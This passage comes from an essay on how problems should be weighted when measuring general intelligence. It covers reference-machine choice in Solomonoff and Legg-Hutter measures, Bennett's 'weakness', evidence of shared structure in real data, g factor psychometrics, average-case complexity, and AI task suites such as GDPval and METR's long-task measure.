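For a 500-bit function and 100,000 examples from a table of a million, this is 1%, or perhaps 2% including the constants that the short formula omits. The guarantee holds for each function separately, so it does not depend on how anyone weights the functions. It is useless for Kolmogorov-random functions, whose complexity is about as large as the table.

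### Reversing a ranking by changing the machine

Changing the reference machine lowers a problem's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, where c is the length in bits of the interpreter the new machine needs to run the old machine's programs. This has a limited effect on prediction, because Solomonoff's bound rises by at most 0.35c, but even a small c can reverse a ranking of agents.

In an environment called Left, an agent that presses the left button first gets a total reward of 1, and an agent that presses the right button first gets nothing. In a second environment, Right, the rewards are swapped. One agent always presses left and another always presses right.

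Hibbard's construction gives two reference machines under which these agents score differently. The first machine runs Left if its program is the single bit 1. If the program starts with ten 0s, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. It accepts no other programs. Left therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The second machine is the same, except that the program 1 runs Right.

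| Agent | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | at least 0.5 | at most 0.001 |
| Always presses right | at most 0.001 | at least 0.5 |

Both machines are universal, and neither lengthens any description by more than ten bits compared with the ordinary computer. Yet each gives one agent about 500 times the score of the other. The same construction works for learners that only answer questions, because a machine can give half the weight to either a function or its twin.

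Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove several general results of this kind:

- For any computable agent, there is a universal prior under which its score is as close as one likes to the maximum. This is true even of an agent that does nothing.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost 0 while another agent scores almost 1.
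- For any universal prior used for scoring, there is a version of AIXI, built with a different prior, that scores almost as badly as any agent can.
- If rewards count only up to a fixed step, there is a universal prior under which all agents have the same score.

The proof of the third result takes a bad policy and defines an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, the environment never gives any reward again. This environment gets about half of the prior's weight. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would have seen in the usual mixture, so it never gets any evidence against the threat of losing all future reward. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward ε from doing so. If ε is 0.001, ordinary programs need only ten extra bits to run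 on the machine that defines the prior.

A predictor that tries only to get the next bit right does not get stuck like this, even with a bad prior, because it sees that bit whatever it guessed. But an agent doesn't find out what a button does if it never presses it. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but a bad prior can prevent this forever.

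Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and their results do not show that a measure based on an ordinary programming language would rank agents absurdly. But requiring only that the machine be universal does not rule out absurd rankings, so someone has to specify which machines are natural.

### The search for a natural machine

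Legg and Hutter already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected, but did not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

Markus Müller tried another way to find a unique answer, by having universal machines simulate one another. Shorter interpreters make a simulation more likely, and a machine's weight would be its long-run share of the simulations. Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of shares exists. Another option is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

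Averaging over machines does not help either, because it replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of how to weight the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that mixtures over all universal machines form the same class of priors as Solomonoff's method with a single machine.

*Realism about the external world* (2026), which uses Solomonoff's prior in a theory of physics, accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. For example, on every machine the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer. If we applied this rule to generality, no agent would rank above any other. Leike and Hutter prove that if agent A gets more reward than agent B in one computable environment, B gets more than A in another. Hibbard's construction can give half the weight to that other environment and almost none to the rest. So whenever A scores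 higher than B under one machine, B scores higher than A under some other machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can settle on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their favourite languages, but the interpreters would count as part of what they know. The constants in the paper's theorems then stay small, and the choice of machine matters little. An agreed machine would make agents' scores comparable, but it would not show that the resulting weights were right. The example with Left and Right needed a difference of only ten bits.

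Solomonoff saw the choice of machine as an advantage because it lets people build what they already know into the system while keeping its ability to eventually find every describable pattern. Human infants, Solomonoff notes, are born with bodies and abilities suited to a certain kind of environment, such as one with air to breathe. A learning system can also build in knowledge by changing its machine after each problem it solves, so that descriptions using what it has learned become shorter.

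This is a good defence of subjectivity in a learner, which has to start from some assumptions and can revise them. It is less convincing for a scale meant to compare learners, because two people with different knowledge would choose different machines and could rank the same learners differently.

### Approximating an uncomputable standard

Universal intelligence is uncomputable because Kolmogorov complexity is. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. They use randomness as an example. If people defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. They argue that it is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and then test for as many patterns as possible.

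A practical test of intelligence could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environments they describe and combine its rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a test of this kind.

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable too, since Putnam's construction defeats every computable one. Solomonoff calls incomputability a desirable feature because no computable method can be complete. In practice, people can use approximations, as they do when they look for a short route through many cities without knowing the shortest one. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents language models as such approximations. Solomonoff admits that nobody can compute a useful limit on how far an approximation is from the ideal.

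Sterkenburg is less satisfied, and concludes that the attempt to find a predictor that is both universal and, in a suitable sense, computable has failed. Averaging over all computable predictors is appealing because the average does almost as well as any method people could use. But the average is not itself computable, so people could not use it.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much worse an approximation can perform than the ideal predictor. If its total logarithmic loss, averaged over sources weighted by simplicity, is at most η bits above the ideal predictor's, its extra prediction error is also of order η on average. But on a single source with weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w, which grows exponentially with the source's complexity.

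For example, suppose η is 0.01 and a source always starts with a string to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of one in a million. An approximation could match the ideal predictor everywhere except after this string, where it gives each of the next 10,000 bits a probability of 50%. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss after a string with a probability of one in a million, so the average extra loss is at most 0.01 bits. Yet on this source, the approximation does no better than random guessing for 10,000 bits in a row.

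An approximate predictor can therefore perform almost perfectly on average and still fail badly on particular complex problems. Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly on rare tasks. They also prove that these failures are limited if no task is much more common in use than it was in training, which is a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks to the training data. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training neural networks on the output of random programs and gradually raising the limits on the programs' length and running time. Li and Teng's results support mixing such data with data from the real world.

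### Bennett's alternative

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) proposes replacing simplicity with "weakness". A rule is weak if it allows many possibilities. Suppose a learner knows that 7 is a right answer and 8 is a wrong one. The rules "the number is 7" and "the number is odd" both fit and are about equally short. Bennett's learner would choose the second because it allows more numbers.

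Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defines simplicity and weakness formally. A vocabulary is a set of basic facts, and a statement is a set of those facts that can be true together. A statement is simple if it has few facts. A statement's weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. If the vocabulary is finite, a program can count these statements, so weakness is computable.

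Within this framework, Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples gives the best chance of getting the whole task right. In Bennett's experiments, weak rules generalised successfully 110% to 500% more often than short ones.

Bennett also argues that a rule's complexity is an artefact of the vocabulary used to express it. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, a single fact could express any rule, and all rules would be equally simple. On this view, simplicity correlates with successful prediction in practice because processes such as natural selection produce vocabularies in which widely useful rules have short expressions.

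Bennett considers weakness objective because it does not need a reference machine, described as an interpreter between an agent and reality. But the vocabulary has much the same role, because adding facts to it changes which tasks exist and how many statements contain a given statement. The proof also assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, which is again equal weighting, but over tasks instead of functions. Bennett defends this assumption by saying that the environment does not favour any goal over another. Even if that is true, agents may meet some tasks more often than others, and some tasks may matter more.

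### Whether simple problems should count the most

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine and had unlimited computing power, simplicity might be the wrong basis for weighting problems. Tasks such as diagnosing an illness or translating a poem take long programs to specify, so they get almost no weight. An agent could do very badly on all of them and its score would barely drop.

Hibbard traces the difficulty to the fact that Legg and Hutter's measure uses programs as questions, whereas Solomonoff's method uses them as candidate answers. It makes sense to prefer short programs as answers, but longer programs make harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard grants that short programs are more likely to occur by chance, which would be a reason to favour them if the weights are supposed to be probabilities.

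Legg and Hutter intend their weights to reward good reasoning, and they use a story to show how reasoning well differs from succeeding. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because it follows from the simplest explanation of what the player has seen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

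Hibbard also points out that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score, because the weights have a finite total. Rewards in the distant future also add little if they are discounted enough for their total to be finite. Leike and Hutter use this to show that an agent could score almost as high as AIXI by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and always taking the same action after that. Such an agent learns nothing, like the lookup table that Chollet warned about. The table would be enormous, so a limit on memory or program length would exclude it. Any other weighting of infinitely many problems would also give nearly all the weight to finitely many of them.

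Hibbard prefers to start with a finite set of environments. In one version, the environments are all machines whose number of internal states lies between two limits, and complex machines can then count for more than simple ones. But Hibbard believes that the physical universe never returns to an earlier state. If the machines never do either, and those with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

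Hibbard's final proposal is to describe environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score. Actions and observations would be numbers, and the language would have built-in arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. This deliberately gives more weight to environments that resemble the physical world.

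## Weighting problems by how often they occur in the world

The fourth step of the argument limits generality to natural problems, and the most direct way to weight those is by how often they come up. Everyday problems would count for a lot, and a table of coin tosses that nobody will ever meet would count for nothing. This weighting needs no reference machine, but it does require that real problems share enough structure for one agent to do well on many of them, and that we know how often each one occurs. There is good evidence of shared structure, but the frequencies are much harder to get because they depend on how one divides the world into problems and where one looks for them.

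### Compressing real data

Hardly any random table has a short description, so compressing a real dataset shows that it did not come from a process that makes all datasets equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the software needed to restore them. If all files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. Part of the saving could have come from a wasteful file format, so they also shuffled the data and compressed it again. The reviews then took 837 megabytes and the speech 9.69 gigabytes.

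Labels are more like answer tables than raw data is. Goldblum and colleagues took classification datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and removed examples until every class was equally common, so that favouring the most common answer could not save space. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then added up the bits needed for the compressed network, the program that runs it (about 2.5 kilobytes) and the labels encoded with the network's help. To keep the compressed networks small, they adjusted only 250 to 2,000 numbers, which controlled a much larger set of parameters. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. The method also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

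### Networks outside their own field

A convolutional network is designed for images. It detects small local patterns in the same way wherever they appear in the picture. Goldblum and colleagues gave these networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a picture in which each pixel represented one column, so neighbouring pixels were not especially related.

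The networks still predicted well, and a bound based on program length accounts for most of their success. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and K is the length in bits of a self-delimiting program for the trained network. With a 10,000-bit program, a million examples and δ = 1%, the last term is 5.9 percentage points. The bound is tighter for rules with shorter programs, whatever the data are about, so it applies to airline delays as well as photographs.

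A similar guarantee covers choosing a model. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if someone picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that its error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also combined a small image network with a large one and penalised use of the large one. On CIFAR-10, the small network alone scored 93.8%, the large one 72.0% and the combination 93.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they scored 69.8%, 81.1% and 81.1% respectively. On CIFAR-100, however, the combination scored about three points lower than the small network.

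A learner can beat chance on many datasets without being well suited to all of them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let neural networks learn their own activation functions, the simple curves that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The standard curve, called ReLU, biases a network towards simple functions. On image classification, the learned curves brought almost no improvement. On 16 tables of real data, networks with ReLU generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap by letting the networks represent more complex functions. In a table, a small change in the input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. So although real problems share a leaning towards simplicity, they differ in how strongly a learner should be biased towards it.

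### A preference for simple sequences

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigns higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues built sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, roughly as it would under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest version did.

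Forecasting models show a similar pattern. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether models called Chronos continue a series of measurements in a simple or a complicated way. The large version favours the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller versions do.

GPT-3 could have learned the preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older model, before training, when its parameters are random numbers. Each version generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 010101… has a complexity of 2. Sequences generated by coin tosses have an average complexity of 98.36.

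| Version of GPT-2 | Average complexity before training | Average complexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, chance cannot explain the difference between 98.36 and 98.00, but the difference is tiny. Nearly all the preference in these long sequences came from training on text, so the result is better evidence about text than about neural networks in general.

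### Learning without natural data

If real problems share structure, a model might learn some of it from artificial data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters and trained a model to predict the output. Random characters contain nothing to learn, but the computation adds repetitions and regularities. Without further training, the model beat chance on all six simple datasets that Bloem tried, and larger models did better. Bloem argues that this does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the method assumes that a computational process with some randomness produced the data.

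Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and used a second model to choose the artificial data. This generator writes short programs, and a learner predicts their output. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes. They instead rewarded the generator for programs that push the learner further in the direction in which it has recently been improving.

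Cowsik and colleagues never updated the learner's parameters on natural data, although they did use English text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its predictions of text, images, speech and melodies still improved steadily as they used more computing power on it. The models were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a search tuned programs to prepare networks for Wikipedia articles. Those programs also prepared networks for children's stories and computer code, almost as well as programs tuned for those kinds of text.

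To explain such transfer, Cowsik and colleagues split what a model needs into two resources:

prediction loss = E + A/N^α + B/C^β + D/U^γ

N is the size of the model, C the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, and U the amount of structure common to many possible worlds. The other letters are constants. Random programs can increase U, but only contact with the world can increase C, because computing alone cannot reveal facts such as the capital of France. A natural distribution would have to include both problems that depend on such facts and problems that depend on common structure, and the experiments with artificial data do not show what the right proportion is.

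### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at MIT, has a more theoretical account of what real problems have in common. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, calls a function compositionally sparse if it can be broken into parts that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of parts grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. For example, the product of eight numbers depends on all eight, but a computer can work it out with seven multiplications of two numbers each.

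They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, sets out the steps:

1. A Turing machine works on a tape of cells. In one step, what happens to a cell depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's internal state.
2. Drawing every cell at every step turns the whole run into a network of small local updates. A run of 1,000 steps needs about a million of them.
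3. Small logic gates, each with at most three inputs, can carry out the updates.
4. A few artificial neurons can imitate each gate, so a deep neural network of moderate size can compute the function.

To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer can need about ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network with the same structure as the function needs about d × ε^(−2). With eight variables and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters for the shallow network and 800 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors.

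Danhofer and colleagues call compositional sparsity a surprisingly mild requirement. It is mild for the functions that people compute, but extremely strict when applied to all functions. A circuit of a million three-input gates on 100-bit inputs can be described in about 68 million bits, while the full answer table has more than 10³⁰ bits. Compositional sparsity therefore excludes practically all Kolmogorov-random functions.

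Being built from small parts does not make a function learnable. Pseudorandom functions are built this way, yet their outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every circuit of moderate size from inputs and outputs alone. Learning can become possible when the examples also show intermediate results. For example, no single bit of a long string reveals anything about whether the string has an odd number of 1s, but the rule is easy to learn from examples that show the running result after each bit.

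In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) add a principle they call genericity, which they describe as a conjecture. Under this principle, the functions we care about should respond noticeably to changes in single inputs, so that a learner that improves by small steps gets useful signals. Even if the conjecture is true, it narrows the set of problems without assigning them weights.

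### One method or many

Structure in the world might still be too irregular for one simple method to exploit. The forum writer DragonGod argues for this view in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which contrasts a single method that works across real problems with a collection of narrow methods, some created as needed.

DragonGod's main evidence is the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. DragonGod reasons that if brains get good at tasks by growing special circuits for them, reality may not be regular enough for a universal method. DragonGod acknowledges contrary evidence, such as the way blind people's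 visual cortex takes on reading braille, and concedes that a better design may exist that evolution did not produce.

A commenter doubts the link between how much structure a problem has and how simple the best method is. Someone searching for high ground on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes has plenty of structure to exploit, but has to find each spike separately. On a single broad hill covered in rubble, the rubble limits how well anyone can do, yet the best method is simple. The commenter adds that a system which creates special methods on the fly can get better at creating them, and that this improvement would carry over to many tasks.

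An agent's generality does not depend on how many parts it has, so an ensemble that does well on every problem is as general as a single method that does. DragonGod's objection matters more for predictions about how quickly AI will improve, which the essay set out to examine.

### Many weightings favour structure

This evidence supports giving little weight to random functions. It doesn't show how to divide the remaining weight among other functions, and that division can determine whether learning is possible.

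Suppose one weighting gives equal weight to every function with a program of at most 10,000 bits, and another covers the same functions but halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. Both exclude nearly all functions of 30-bit inputs. Under the equal weighting, most of the weight falls on functions that need almost 10,000 bits, because there are far more long programs than short ones. A learner with 1,000 yes-or-no examples gets at most 1,000 bits of information from the answers, which is too little to identify such a function. Under the other weighting, much of the weight falls on functions that a learner can identify from a few examples.

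Cowsik and colleagues showed experimentally that this matters in practice. They compared their generator with a fixed weighting like Solomonoff's, which draws from the same programs but gives short ones more weight. Learners trained on the fixed weighting improved much more slowly. None of the 164 million programs drawn from it produced the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, while the generator produced all of these within its first 512 rounds.

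Measuring the structure in data does not determine how much weight each problem should get either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By design, the measure does not depend on whether that structure is relevant to any particular task.

### What counts as one problem

To count how often problems occur, we first have to decide where one problem ends and the next begins. Suppose a test gives equal weight to arithmetic and driving, and an agent is perfect at arithmetic but no better than chance at driving. If the questions are all yes-or-no, the agent's generality is 0.25. If the test's designers split arithmetic into ten tasks, such as adding, subtracting and working out percentages, and give every task equal weight, the same agent's generality rises to 0.45.

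Fixing the total weight of arithmetic in advance would prevent this, but then someone has to decide that arithmetic is one family of problems and driving another. Hernández-Orallo notes that even changing the pass mark is like creating another task. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, networks that classified handwritten digits did better than networks that estimated them as numbers, although the pictures and the right answers were the same.

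Treating each problem as a function removes the vagueness but turns one everyday problem into a huge number of functions. "Is there a cat in this picture?" has borderline cases, and each way of deciding them gives a different function. If one person answered the question for a million pictures, about 2 to the power of 80,800 functions would match at least 99% of those answers. Someone would still have to decide whether to count all these functions as one problem or many.

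### Where to sample from

Sampling problems by frequency requires choosing where to draw them from, such as the internet, the world's workplaces, one person's life or the whole physical universe. In the universe as a whole, a random point is almost certainly in nearly empty space. Different animals also meet different problems, so the natural distribution for bats differs from the one for bees.

The method of sampling matters even within one office. An insurance office decides 1,000 claims in a week, and each decision is yes or no. Two programs, A and B, have these invented accuracies:

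| Kind of claim | Claims | Staff time per claim | Total staff time | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost luggage | 800 | 3 minutes | 40 hours | 95% | 80% |
| Car damage | 150 | 20 minutes | 50 hours | 70% | 75% |
| Disputed injury | 50 | 6 hours | 300 hours | 55% | 85% |

An inspector who picks claims at random from the files will mostly see lost luggage. With this weighting, A beats guessing by an average of 39 points and B by 30, so A is more general. An inspector who walks in at random moments and asks what the staff are working on will mostly see disputed injuries. With that weighting, A beats guessing by an average of 11 points and B by 33, so B is more general. Both inspectors have correctly sampled the work of the same office in the same week.

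Cowsik and colleagues report a real reversal of this kind. They compared their self-play method with training on artificial grammars, which generate nested structures like those of sentences. The grammars prepared models better for text and code, but self-play was much better for images, music, audio and speech. Models trained on the grammars would therefore do better on a test drawn from written documents, while those trained by self-play would probably do better on a test that gave each of these types of data equal weight.

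### Rare problems that matter

A problem's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a power station operator faces one emergency in every 100,000 decisions. An agent that handles every routine decision correctly but always fails in emergencies would get a nearly perfect score if each decision counted equally. A random test of 1,000 decisions would have about a 1% chance of including an emergency.

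The usual remedy is to multiply each problem's frequency by the harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is an emergency. If a mistake in an emergency does 10,000 times as much harm as a routine one, emergencies get 9% of the weight. If it does a million times as much, they get 91%. People who agree on the frequencies can therefore disagree about how to weight most of the score, and they may have little evidence about the harm done by events that have hardly ever happened. The weights also depend on whose harm is counted, so they express values as well as facts and can't be set by surveying the world alone.

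### Agents that change their problems

How often a problem occurs can depend on who is solving it, but a weighting based on frequency assumes that it doesn't. Spammers change their messages once a filter starts catching them, so the filter's record on last year's messages overstates how well it will do. When a company gives its easy requests to a program, its staff are left with the harder ones, and their success rate can fall even though they are as good as before.

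The weights in the formula would then depend on the agent:

generality of A = sum over problems f of weight(f, A) × advantage(A, f)

Under this version, an agent could raise its score by avoiding problems it cannot solve. Two agents would also be taking different tests, so their scores would no longer be comparable. Using the frequencies from before either agent arrived makes the scores comparable again, but those frequencies may be out of date if the agents have since changed the world. Self-play is an extreme case, because the generator picks new problems according to what the learner can currently learn.

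### Calling natural whatever we can learn

This approach can also become circular. If we define natural problems as the ones that successful learners can solve, successful learners are general by definition. By the same reasoning, a learner that always expects patterns to reverse would count as general if we defined natural problems as the ones it can solve.

The evidence of shared structure is partly open to this objection. People usually collect a dataset because they expect its columns to help predict its labels, and they are more likely to publish it if some method works on it. A repository like OpenML is therefore not a random sample of the tables one could assemble. Teney and colleagues note that image classification guided the development of deep learning. When they let a network learn its activation function for such images, starting from ReLU, it learned one close to a function researchers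 already used. They conclude that researchers had converged by trial and error on designs suited to popular tasks. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), an earlier review of Poggio's line of work, conjectures that the wiring of the human cortex imposes compositionality, which then appears in language and in the problems people worry about.

The objection applies only partly to these experiments. Nobody designed convolutional networks for airline delays, and the self-play learners had never trained on photographs or melodies. Their success shows that some structure extends beyond the problems these systems were built for or trained on. But people still chose the photographs and melodies. Goldblum and colleagues concede that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real datasets, so their results may not hold for all real datasets.

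Designers of a stricter test would commit to a source of problems before anyone builds the agents, and would keep the problems that every agent fails. This would remove the circularity, but they would still have to choose the source.

### Intelligence tests and the g factor

Psychologists have had to choose problems for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between people's scores on different tests to a common factor, g. A person's g score is roughly an average of their test scores, with more weight on the tests that correlate most with the rest.

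The weights are calculated from the data, so they depend on which tests the psychologist included. Suppose a battery has three verbal and three spatial tests. Tests of the same kind have a correlation of 0.7, and tests of different kinds 0.3. If g is the first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation, each kind gets half the total weight. Adding six similar verbal tests raises the verbal share to 84%, although only three-quarters of the tests are verbal. Splitting a task into several tests can therefore change g too, although methods that first group similar tests reduce the effect.

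The choice of test battery often matters less for comparing people than this suggests. In *Just One g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three test batteries and found that the g factors from the three correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher. If broad batteries rank people almost identically, psychologists can compare people without knowing the true distribution of problems.

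That agreement was found in people, and Hernández-Orallo stresses that g is a property of a population. With other tasks or other test-takers, the common factor could be stronger or weaker. In a competition for programs that play many video games, the organisers found that the best program varied from game to game. We would learn much less from a single factor about such programs than about people.

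Test makers also leave out questions that everyone in their chosen population gets right or everyone gets wrong, because these cannot distinguish between people. So recognising a cup or following a simple conversation gets almost no weight, however often people do it. This makes sense for comparing people, but it could miss the most important differences between a person and a machine.

### Average-case complexity

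Computer scientists face a similar choice when they ask how hard a problem is on typical inputs. In the 1980s Leonid Levin founded a theory of average-case complexity in which a problem always comes with a probability distribution over its inputs, because a method can be fast on average under one distribution and slow under another.

Levin also had to define "fast on average" carefully. Suppose a program takes 2ⁿ steps on one of the 2ⁿ inputs of n bits and n steps on each of the others. Its average is about n + 1 steps. On a slower computer that squares every running time, that one input takes 4ⁿ steps and the average is more than 2ⁿ. Levin's definition takes a suitable root of each running time before averaging. In this example, taking the square root undoes the slowdown, so the program counts as fast on both computers.

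Theorists usually allow any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. This covers many ways inputs might arise, and theorists don't have to decide which distributions are natural. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if some problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) is hard on average under such a distribution, then some problem in NP is also hard on average under the uniform distribution. The exact distribution therefore matters less for whether hard problems exist, but it still matters for predicting how a particular method will perform.

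Simplicity weighting is a bad model of typical inputs. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that under a universal distribution, a program's average running time is as bad as its worst, up to a constant factor. For any given program, the slowest input of each length has a short description, "the input of this length on which this program takes longest", so simplicity weighting gives it a share of the weight that does not shrink as inputs get longer. If that share is one in a thousand, the average is at least a thousandth of the worst case.

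In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo imagines a teacher trying to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss with problems he cannot solve. In Heuristica, one of the possible worlds Impagliazzo describes, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. In other worlds, the teacher can easily produce hard problems, and in some of them can produce the solutions too. The difficulty of a typical problem can therefore depend on who poses it and how much effort they put into making it hard.

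### Suites of tasks for AI

Developers of AI tests now often discuss how well their tasks represent real work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, draws on 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Its designers picked occupations by total pay and required most of the work to be digital. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The public part of the test has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so registered nurses count as much as film and video editors. The United States has about three million nurses but only tens of thousands of film and video editors. The designers acknowledge that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the test leaves out manual work and work that depends on talking to other people.

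So official statistics determine which occupations GDPval includes, but most of its other choices are conventions. It weights each occupation equally, measures importance by US pay, and relies on the professionals' own idea of a typical task. The result is a reasonable sample of one kind of work in one country. Weighting occupations by their number of workers instead could change which model comes first, as in the insurance office.

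METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, samples tasks by length instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on software and research tasks and estimated how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. They acknowledged that their 170 tasks differ from everyday work in that a program can score most of the answers, the surroundings rarely change while the model is working, and other people seldom interfere. They rated the longer tasks for the "messiness" of everyday work and found that models did worse on the messier ones.

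They also had to deal with families of similar tasks, so they weighted each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. Ten versions of one task then count for about 3.2 times as much as a single task. This is a sensible compromise between counting them as ten problems and counting them as one, but nothing about the tasks requires a square root in particular. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and added more long ones, which meant estimating the abilities of existing models again on a different mix of problems.

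## Whether human beings are a case of general intelligence

Many definitions of general intelligence use people as the standard instead of choosing a set of problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do people's paid jobs. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from test results. But AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using psychologists' work on testing it in people, as *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) points out.

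These definitions don't specify which people they refer to. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two ideas that writers often confuse. One is that an average educated person can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that humankind as a whole is general, because someone can specialise in almost any task. Few people are good at surgery, plumbing and chess, but humankind includes people who are good at each, so the second standard is much harder to meet.

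Goldfeder and colleagues object that both ideas are circular because they define generality in human terms and then present humans as the model of it. This circularity is harmless if AGI is just a name for human-level ability, but it is a mistake to use the definition as evidence that people can handle most of the problems there are.

### The dispute of December 2025

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, denied on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. According to Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, LeCun thinks people seem general to themselves because they are general across all the problems they can imagine,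 but there are many they cannot imagine.

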